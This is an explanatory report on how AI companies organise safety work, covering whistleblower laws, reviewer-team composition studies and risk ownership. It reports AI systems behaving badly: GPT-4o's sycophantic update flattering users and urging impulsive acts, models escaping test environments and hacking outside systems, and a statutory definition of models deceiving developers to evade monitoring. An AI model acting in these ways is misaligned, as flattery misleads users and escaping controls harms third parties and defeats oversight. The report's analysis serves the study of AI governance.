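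Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists separate channels for different concerns, including an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes that the published policy for the anonymous channel doesn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not made public. Someone who knows the Responsible Scaling Policy well can tell whether a concern belongs in the anonymous channel. A customer-support worker who notices users becoming dangerously dependent on a chatbot might have to raise it in the general forum.

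Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct, though, describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the company's wider workforce.

None of the six companies that AIWI had rated by June 2026 published figures on how people used these channels or what happened afterwards, so outsiders can't tell which jobs the reports come from. In interviews described in AIWI's *AI Companies*, many current and former insiders didn't know about or understand their company's system. One said even asking about it felt uncomfortable, and another said managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies and doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so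 these accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### What California protects

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The special whistleblower protection does depend on a person's job. The text that the California Legislature passed limits it to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

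- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), causing injury or damage.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring or controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Large companies must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Those updates address the lack of feedback that the Australian doctors and nurses complained about most.

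A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before harm occurs, contrary to a San Francisco Public Press report that it protects people only afterward. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk poses a danger, and a risk exists before anyone gets hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees qualify, not what they can report.

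It isn't entirely clear which staff qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53, and a court may have to decide. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

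An engineer outside the group can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reasonably believes the employer is breaking the law and reports it to the government, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 broadens this older protection by creating new legal duties. For example, an engineer could report that a large company had ignored its own published safety framework, made seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or failed to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

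Suppose a data engineer and a safety researcher at the same company both believe that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that managers plan to release it without adequate safeguards. The safety researcher can report this to the attorney general. Unless a court reads the definition broadly, the data engineer must first identify a law that the company has broken. The company has broken one if it skipped safeguards that its framework promises. If the framework is vague, it may not have, and the data engineer then has weaker protection than the researcher for reporting the same danger on the same evidence.

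The data engineer could ask the safety researcher to report the concern instead, but it would then reach the authorities only if the researcher also took it seriously.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, along with contractors and board members. Lawmakers narrowed this group in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would misuse the protection and expose trade secrets. LawAI says one advantage of the narrower group is that people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But limiting where people can send confidential information would also protect trade secrets, without assuming that only safety staff notice serious dangers.

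### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, but it protects reports of breaches of EU law rather than of danger in general. The EU AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach. In November 2025, the EU launched a secure tool for reporting AI concerns, according to Transformer.

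In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closest to protecting staff regardless of job role. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they don't work on safety and the company hasn't broken any law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The plan was still a proposal on 20 August, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed it since.

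Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the act but think it probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms or disclosures to the media. An alignment researcher worried about systems that don't exist yet might therefore get less protection from it than a security engineer who has found a flaw in an existing system.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
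|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53's main duties | In force |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Breaches of the law | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |
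| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, plus contractors in the 2026 version | Substantial and specific dangers, security flaws, breaches of the law | Proposed |

### Concerns from people in the wrong job

Contractors are the clearest gap in California's whistleblower protections. LawAI notes that frontier AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, yet neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers them. A contractor who discovers that a model can plan a cyberattack may therefore have less protection than an employee who reads about it in the test report. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but a company policy is easier to change than a law.

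Employees who notice smaller or slower harms are in a similar position. Jones's concern about violent images would not have met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and neither would a product manager's worry that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated. They would instead have to show that the company was breaking the law. Engineers and product managers may find that hard, just as practitioners struggled with the EU AI Act's risk categories. A lawyer could identify the breach more easily but may never see how the model behaves.

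Official figures could make these gaps harder to spot. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53, but the law doesn't require the summary to include reports from anyone else. Someone who reads only those figures might conclude that only safety staff at AI companies notice serious dangers.

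## Which jobs should an AI company's safety teams include?

An AI company should have several people look for hazards separately, and some of them should know things the others don't, such as how attackers get into a system. It's less clear whether a mix of jobs is valuable in itself. In the closest experiments, from the 1990s, people reviewed software documents from different points of view, and the results conflict. Nobody appears to have compared safety teams with different mixes of jobs at AI companies, so most of this section is inference.

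### What each extra reviewer adds

Suppose three people review the retailer's refund agent and each finds half of its hazards. If one person's success with a hazard has no bearing on anyone else's, together they find

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

If they all find the same half, they find 50%, and the company has paid for two reviews that added nothing.

Most teams probably fall somewhere in between, because some hazards are easy for everyone to spot. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each one of the easy hazards, which make up half of the agent's hazards, and a 10% chance for each of the hard ones, which make up the other half. Each reviewer still finds half of the hazards on average, but the three together find only about 64%: nearly all the easy ones and 27% of the hard ones.

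A fourth reviewer with the same abilities would raise the total to 67%. If the company instead added a lawyer who misses every easy hazard but has a 40% chance of spotting each hard one, the total would rise to 78%, even though the lawyer would find only 20% of the hazards, fewer than anyone else on the team.

A company should therefore choose reviewers for what they find that the others miss, which individual test scores don't show.

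### Estimating what everyone missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists can roughly indicate how many hazards neither has found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose a security engineer finds 20 hazards, a lawyer finds 15, and five are on both lists. The lawyer has found five of the engineer's 20, or a quarter. If the lawyer is equally good at finding all the other hazards, then the lawyer's 15 are a quarter of the total, so there are about 60. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general formula for two reviewers:

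total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common

Here that is (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60. The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so about 30 remain.

This assumes that a hazard the engineer found is as likely as any other to be on the lawyer's list. That's unlikely if their jobs lead them to look for different things. In the table below, there are really only 40 hazards. The engineer is good at finding technical ones and the lawyer is good at finding legal ones. The last column shows how many we would expect both to find if their finds were independent within each type.

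| Hazards | True number | Engineer finds | Lawyer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 20 | 16 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Legal | 20 | 4 | 12 | 2.4 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 15 | 4.8 |

The overlap is still about five, so the formula still gives about 60. The company would think that 30 hazards remained when only about ten did. The lists overlap so little because the reviewers were looking for different things, and this small overlap inflates the formula's estimate of how many hazards are still hidden.

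The estimate can also be too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on counting deaths at work in Norway, explains that this happens when being recorded in one register makes a death more likely to be recorded in another. For example, a doctor who knows that the police and labour inspectors are investigating a death may be more likely to record it as work-related. Similarly, if the engineer tells the lawyer about the worst hazards, their lists will overlap more and the agent will look safer than it is.

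In ordinary software reviews, underestimates seem more common. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. These reviewers had no assigned specialities, so their lists probably overlapped more than those of an engineer and a lawyer would.

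A company with only two or three reviewers shouldn't rely on the estimate to decide whether an agent is safe. But a small overlap between the security engineer's list and the lawyer's is a good reason to add a second security engineer. If the two engineers' lists are also very different, many technical hazards probably remain undiscovered. If they are nearly the same, the engineer and the lawyer were probably looking for different things, although the two engineers could share a blind spot.

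### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

The closest thing to a controlled test of a mixed safety team is an experiment on perspective-based reading, a way of reviewing software documents. Reviewers all check the same description of what a planned program must do, looking for defects such as missing or contradictory requirements, but each reads it from a different point of view. Someone reading as a tester writes a test for each requirement, a designer sketches a design, and a user drafts a manual.

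Basili, Green and colleagues tried this in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* with software developers who worked for NASA, 12 in a 1994 pilot and another 14 in 1995. Each developer first reviewed two documents using NASA's usual method. Two days later, they learned one of the three roles and used it to review two more. One document each day was about NASA's flight software, and the other was about a cash machine or a parking garage. The researchers had put 15 to 29 known defects in each document.

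The developers worked alone. Basili and colleagues then combined their results into every possible team of three and counted a defect as found if anyone on the team had found it. The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a gain at least as large.

| Run and type of document | Usual method | One reader in each role | Due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine or garage | 44.3% | 52.9% | 7% |
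| 1994, flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 43% |
| 1995, cash machine or garage | 48.2% | 62.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1995, flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 4% |

The 1995 results look like good support for mixed teams, but individuals improved too. On the cash machine and garage documents, the average developer found 24.6% of the defects with the usual method and 32.1% with an assigned role. If three people's finds were independent, that improvement alone would raise a team's total from

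1 − (1 − 0.246)³ ≈ 57% to 1 − (1 − 0.321)³ ≈ 69%

That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, and the actual gain was 14. So most of the actual gain probably came from each person finding more defects, not from people in different roles finding different ones.

Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the new method second. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had learned the new method might have kept using it when asked to go back to the old one. They acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the effect of practice from that of the method.

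### Did the roles find different defects?

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested whether people in different roles find different defects. They divided 30 students near the end of their master's degrees evenly among the three roles and used the same cash machine and garage documents. The roles did not differ significantly in how many defects people found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. Of the 48 defects found across the two documents, 20 were found by readers in all three roles and only eight by readers in just one.

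Regnell and colleagues also published how many of the five readers in each role found each defect. We can use these counts to calculate how many defects the average team of three would have found.

| Team | Garage (30 defects) | Cash machine (29 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Three users | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Three designers | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| Three testers | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| One of each | 14.3 | 14.9 |

The mixed team came second on both documents, beating the average single-role team by less than half a defect. Users did best on one document and worst on the other, although with so few readers this could be chance. If this difference is real, a mixed team is never the best choice, but it avoids the worst one when nobody knows in advance which role will suit the document.

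Results from other experiments are mixed. Regnell and colleagues describe two, with 51 and 66 students, in which students with assigned roles found more defects than those without. In the larger experiment, the benefit was clear for students with little or moderate experience but not for the most experienced. In the smaller one, students in different roles did not differ significantly in how well they found any of five types of defect.

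In a related method, each reviewer looks for an assigned type of defect, which is closer to what a specialist does. It worked in a study of 48 students and again with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Two other studies found no significant benefit, and a third found a significant benefit for only one of its two documents.

Hayes analysed these five studies together in 1999 and noticed that both successes were in the United States, while the other three studies were in Europe. A plausible guess at the reason is that one of the documents was about cruise control, which was more common in American cars. Telling people what to look for may not help much if they don't know how the product is supposed to work.

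In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments on assigned roles and found no clear benefit. Teams with assigned roles did better than teams without a method but worse than teams with a checklist. He also found strong signs of researcher bias.

The students in these experiments had similar training and were only playing the roles of testers and designers, so the results don't show that people who actually hold different jobs find the same hazards. An engineer asked to read as a lawyer would still lack a lawyer's knowledge of the law. But the experiments do suggest that a company can't get the benefits of a mixed team just by assigning different roles to similar people.

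### Mixed teams at work

Teams with a wider range of professional backgrounds perform very slightly better on average. *Diversity and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis of 615 reports, found a correlation of 0.042 between job-related diversity and performance. At that strength, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would do better about 51% of the time.

The correlation varies widely around the average. The researchers estimated that the true value lies between −0.15 and 0.23 in about 80% of cases, so a mix of jobs probably helps some teams and hurts others. It is mildly encouraging for AI companies that, across all types of diversity, the link was stronger for research and development teams (0.058) than for others (0.020), and that the difference was most noticeable for job-related diversity.

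These figures have limited relevance to safety teams, though. "Job-related" included how long people had worked somewhere as well as what they did. Many of the teams consisted of top managers, and performance often meant something like profit. A safety team that delays a launch to fix a serious hazard might look like a poor performer on that measure.

Mixed teams can also find it harder to work together. Joshi and Roh (2009) describe research by Schippers and colleagues in which diverse teams had more useful debates about their work in the short run but not over longer periods. People who have worked together for a long time may start to blame disagreements on personality and stop trying to resolve them. The teams in this research differed in more than profession, but construction managers and workers also tend to doubt each other's judgement about safety. If AI staff behave similarly, it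 may be better to assemble a mixed group for each launch than to keep the same group for years.

Meetings don't reliably help people find more problems. In three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues describe, review meetings produced no net gain. Teams found some new defects by talking, but their final lists omitted about as many that members had found alone. A team of four engineers and a lawyer could easily lose the lawyer's unusual concern this way if the engineers don't understand it. Meetings may still be useful for other reasons, such as deciding what to do about a hazard.

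### How OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety work out of separate teams and into the rest of the company. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson disputing this: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

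TNW points out that the *Financial Times* had described much the same arrangement. The disagreement seems mostly about whether specialists spread across several groups still count as a team.

Three earlier teams had already gone.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Study how to control AI smarter than people | OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research division in 2024, after its leaders quit |
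| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence | Ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months |

TNW describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported Mission Alignment's end as several researchers at AI companies were resigning or warning about the technology.

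OpenAI's main argument for integration is that safety staff can do more if they are involved early. In July 2026, it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, chief research officer Mark Chen said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI also still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year.

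Critics worry that safety will become less of a priority. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought their scepticism of the 2024 reorganisation was justified, even though the article's title partly supports the change. An executive in charge of both research and safety has to weigh one against the other, and outsiders may never learn of a disagreement.

The *Challenger* accident can be used to argue both for involving safety staff earlier and for keeping them separate from people with a launch to deliver. Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call about whether to launch, and Thiokol's vice-president of engineering dropped his objection to launching when he was told to think like a manager.

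Frequent reorganisation also has disadvantages. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had left by mid-August: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. People like these know which hazards the company has already considered and why it dismissed some of them, and a new team may have to work that out again.

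Axios also cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI was in the middle of a messy reorganisation of its alignment teams when it emerged that its models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation contributed to the incidents. These reports also give little detail about which professions the teams included, so OpenAI's history can't show which mix works best.

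### Central teams, embedded specialists and rotation

A central safety team can compare hazards across products and has less reason to care about any one launch date, but it may hear about a product late. A specialist embedded in a product team hears about the product from the start, but may gradually adopt the team's outlook, as the research on executives' beliefs suggests. A company could embed specialists and have the central team decide their pay and promotion. This compromise seems sensible, but there is no direct evidence that it works.

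Rotation, in which people move between product and safety jobs, is meant to spread knowledge and keep anyone's outlook from becoming too fixed. It is based on the assumption that a job changes what a person notices, which is plausible given the evidence but not proven. OpenAI has used a limited form, with one-year terms for the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group, which advises executives on severe risks. The company said it wanted to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotating only the leader is easier than moving a whole team, but it spreads less knowledge.

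Anthropic has several specialised teams. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it pointed to work on alignment, interpretability (how models work internally), safeguards, and red teaming (testing a model by playing the attacker). It has also advertised for a programme manager to connect research, product and safety teams, which suggests that it sees problems with keeping them apart. In its own answers for the index, Meta listed a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

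Google DeepMind also works on interpretability and has released tools that it describes as "a microscope" for looking inside models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every frontier AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing.

These teams are named for what they study, so their names don't show what backgrounds their members have. Anthropic's alignment, interpretability and red teams could all consist of people with similar training in machine learning. If so, they might be more like Regnell and colleagues' students, who had different instructions but similar backgrounds, than like a team with a lawyer and a security engineer. A company could show whether this is so by publishing how many people in each job work on its safety teams.

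### Does authority matter more?

A safety team with the right mix of jobs won't help if executives ignore it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement, and that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but its criticisms are specific, and the companies could answer them by publishing their rules.

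The *Challenger* accident also supports this objection. Thiokol's engineers had recognised the hazard and reported it to people who could have stopped the launch. Adding a lawyer or another engineer to the conference call might have changed little, because the call needed someone both able and willing to say no.

But authority can't replace noticing hazards, because nobody can stop a launch over a hazard that nobody has found. The share of all hazards that a company acts on is the share its staff find multiplied by the share of those it acts on. The largest gain in Basili and colleagues' experiment was from 48.2% to 62.4% of defects found. If a company acts on half of the hazards its staff find, the same proportional gain would do as much good as keeping the team unchanged and acting on 65% of what it finds.

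If a company's safety staff keep raising hazards that executives dismiss, hiring more kinds of specialist won't help much. If executives usually listen but incidents keep surprising everyone, the team probably lacks some kind of knowledge. A company can tell which problem it has by checking, after each incident, whether anyone had raised the hazard beforehand.

### Choosing reviewers for the refund agent

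A reasonable team for the refund agent would include a developer who built it, a security engineer, an evaluator, an alignment researcher and a lawyer. Someone from customer support should also take part, because they know what customers write.

The case for including a security engineer and a lawyer is fairly strong, because studies found that many AI practitioners knew little about attacks on models or struggled with the EU AI Act's risk categories. By the same reasoning, a review of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon should include a biologist. The case for including a support worker is weaker, because it rests on evidence that miners and building workers rate nearby hazards as more serious, rather than on tests of what support staff notice.

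There is better evidence for how the team should work than for who should be on it. The reviewers should each write a list of hazards before they talk, and someone should make sure that every item reaches the final list, because meetings lose about as many items as they add. Each reviewer should also have specific things to look for. Assigned roles did better than unstructured reading in some experiments, and prompts helped the construction students. It's unclear which kind of guidance is best, because the evidence on checklists conflicts. Ciolkowski found that teams with checklists did better than teams with assigned roles, but three experiments that Regnell and colleagues describe found no significant difference between checklists and unstructured reading.

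No good evidence supports any particular ratio of engineers to lawyers, central teams over embedded specialists, or moving people between jobs every year.

A company could improve on those guesses by copying Basili and colleagues' method. It could plant 20 known hazards in a test version of the agent, ask the reviewers to work alone, and record who finds what. Combining the reviewers' lists to simulate every possible team would then show which jobs find hazards that the others miss. The main weakness is that the company can plant only hazards that someone has thought of, so the exercise can't show who would notice an unforeseen one.

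## How does a new risk get an owner?

A risk can go unmanaged for years even after several people report it, because nobody has the job of deciding who should deal with it. Laws and company policies on AI assign responsibility mostly for risks that are already on a list. The most detailed evidence on unowned risks comes from a fault in General Motors cars, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. There is also one well-documented AI case, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

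### Why more witnesses can mean less action

Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays more to customers who sound angry. If only one support worker notices, there might be a 60% chance that this worker goes to a manager and insists on a decision. Now suppose five people notice, and each knows that the others have. Each might expect somebody else to take it up, so the chance that any one of them insists might fall to 10%. The chance that at least one of them does is then

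1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 41%

The four extra witnesses have made a decision less likely, but this depends on how much people leave to each other. If each person's chance fell only to 20%, the chance of a decision would be 67% with five witnesses, slightly higher than with one.

According to *No One to Blame* (2026), responsibility shared between several roles or teams can become so diluted that no one is answerable when an AI system does harm. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". A risk needs an owner before the harm occurs, because afterwards it is usually too late to decide how to handle it.

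### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors began to recall small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the key turned too easily in the ignition. A knock or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags then wouldn't inflate in a crash. By the summer of 2015, more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the ignition switch, according to *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016).

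GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. Many people had noticed the fault. Test drivers reported sudden shutdowns in 1999 and 2002, and customers began reporting them in 2004. In 2005, an employee whose car had cut out at 45 miles an hour emailed several engineers and managers, calling it "a serious safety problem" and predicting a big recall.

According to a chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM opened a problem report in October 2004 and closed it without action, recording that the part met requirements. But Valukas told the Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The people investigating the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

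In March 2005, engineers took possible solutions to two committees. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, because they were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another. The presentation to that committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. In June, GM opened an investigation into stalling and closed it five days later with a plan to send dealers a bulletin.

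GM's engineers saw stalling as an inconvenience to customers and did not understand that when the key slipped, the airbags stopped working too. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the ignition switch received less attention once they had defined the problem this way, and that cost then affected efforts to fix it. GM staff consistently told his team that cost should not matter when safety was at stake. But because the engineers had not recognized stalling as a safety problem, committees spent their time debating whether a fix was worth the money.

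Taking charge of a problem could also be expensive. According to Valukas's report, which Jennings and Trautman quote, managers who wanted a change that would affect other vehicles became responsible for the cost in those vehicles as well as their own. Someone who took on the Cobalt's switch might therefore have had to pay for changes to other models, so managers had a reason to leave the problem to a colleague.

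At a U.S. House hearing, members discussed two habits described in Valukas's report. In the "GM salute", employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people to show that someone else was responsible. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed to a plan that they had no intention of carrying out. One employee had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

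Valukas concluded that "everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility". According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), he found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees". WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, quotes another of his findings: "No single person owned any decision." The committees rarely kept minutes, so it was often hard even to tell who had sat on them.

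This explanation suits GM's executives, because a failure that belonged to nobody is easier to defend than a decision by someone senior. The board commissioned the report while the company faced lawsuits and a possible prosecution. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety accused Valukas of leaving out evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the accusation is right, some people knew enough to take ownership and chose not to, and a better system for assigning risks might not have changed their minds.

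### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

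Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, conversations with expert testers, safety tests and a small user trial. The automated test results generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

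OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' unease, and it chose the measurements. It later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on this risk. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and thought the ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. The trial also relied on what users liked, including the same kind of rating. If people enjoy flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

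Unlike the GM committees, someone at OpenAI did make a decision, and the company reversed it within days. OpenAI seems to have lacked a person responsible for sycophancy, who could have turned a vague feeling into a question and asked for a test before the launch. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not say who attended the discussion or what their jobs were.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. But the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so flattery given to an ordinary user asking for advice fell outside their main focus.

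OpenAI made several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the strength of testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good.
- It began to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback.
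- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to act on testers' impressions is the most useful of these for a new risk, because nobody can write a test for a risk they haven't thought of. The new sycophancy tests help only with sycophancy. OpenAI also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, but it did not say who would give that approval, or who should follow up when a tester feels that something is wrong but can't say what.

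### Risks that arise between teams

The Cobalt's ignition switch was dangerous because it could disable the airbags. OpenAI thought that several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone might together have made the model sycophantic. In both cases, people could have checked their own part competently and still missed the danger.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem between companies. A business that uses an AI system may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential or was unaware of creating it. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' products interact, and might not appear until someone uses the finished system.

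Developers often don't see a new risk as their responsibility. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study of how people who build parts of AI systems view responsibility. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, and so might ignore harm elsewhere. Some of IBM's agent developers took a similar view of other teams' components. In a smaller study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with their users.

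It's reasonable for engineers to concentrate on what they can control, since someone who writes a library for reading images can't supervise everyone who uses it. But when everybody does this, nobody looks after the connections between components. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. These studies show how engineers and companies talk about responsibility, but they don't measure how many risks go unmanaged.

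Anthropic had a problem of this kind in 2026, when its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that one outside partner had built the test environments in all four incidents. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the partner's environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, although it also blamed the models' behaviour.

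Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither knew the connection was open, and either could have found out by checking it beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Perhaps each assumed that the other had checked. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover any of them until July.

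Adding staff doesn't help with a hazard that lies outside everyone's assignment. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But the effort missed the test environments, "and third-party evaluations above all", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Owners, overseers and auditors

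ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, says an organisation's leaders should identify risk owners. It also says organisations should identify risks whether or not they control the source. Under ISO 31000, then, a company that tests its models in a partner's environment should have its own risk owner for leaks from that environment. But the standard is voluntary, and an owner can take charge of a risk only after someone has identified it.

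The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020, divides the work among three groups:

- People who run an activity manage the risks it creates. For the refund agent, this would be the product team.
- Specialists in areas such as security or compliance advise them, monitor the risks and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the arrangements work and report to the board.

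Under this model, the product team owns a new risk from the refund agent by default, even if a security engineer discovered it. This helps by settling ownership in advance, but the product team might still assume that the security engineer will deal with the risk because the engineer understands it best.

Banks have long used the model, with mixed results. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The boundaries between the groups had blurred, and the staff who earned the money had more status than those meant to challenge them. An AI company could easily have the same problem if the people who launch products outrank the people who question them.

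### What the rules ask of AI companies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on ownership. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. This structure is close to the three lines model with a board overseeing it.

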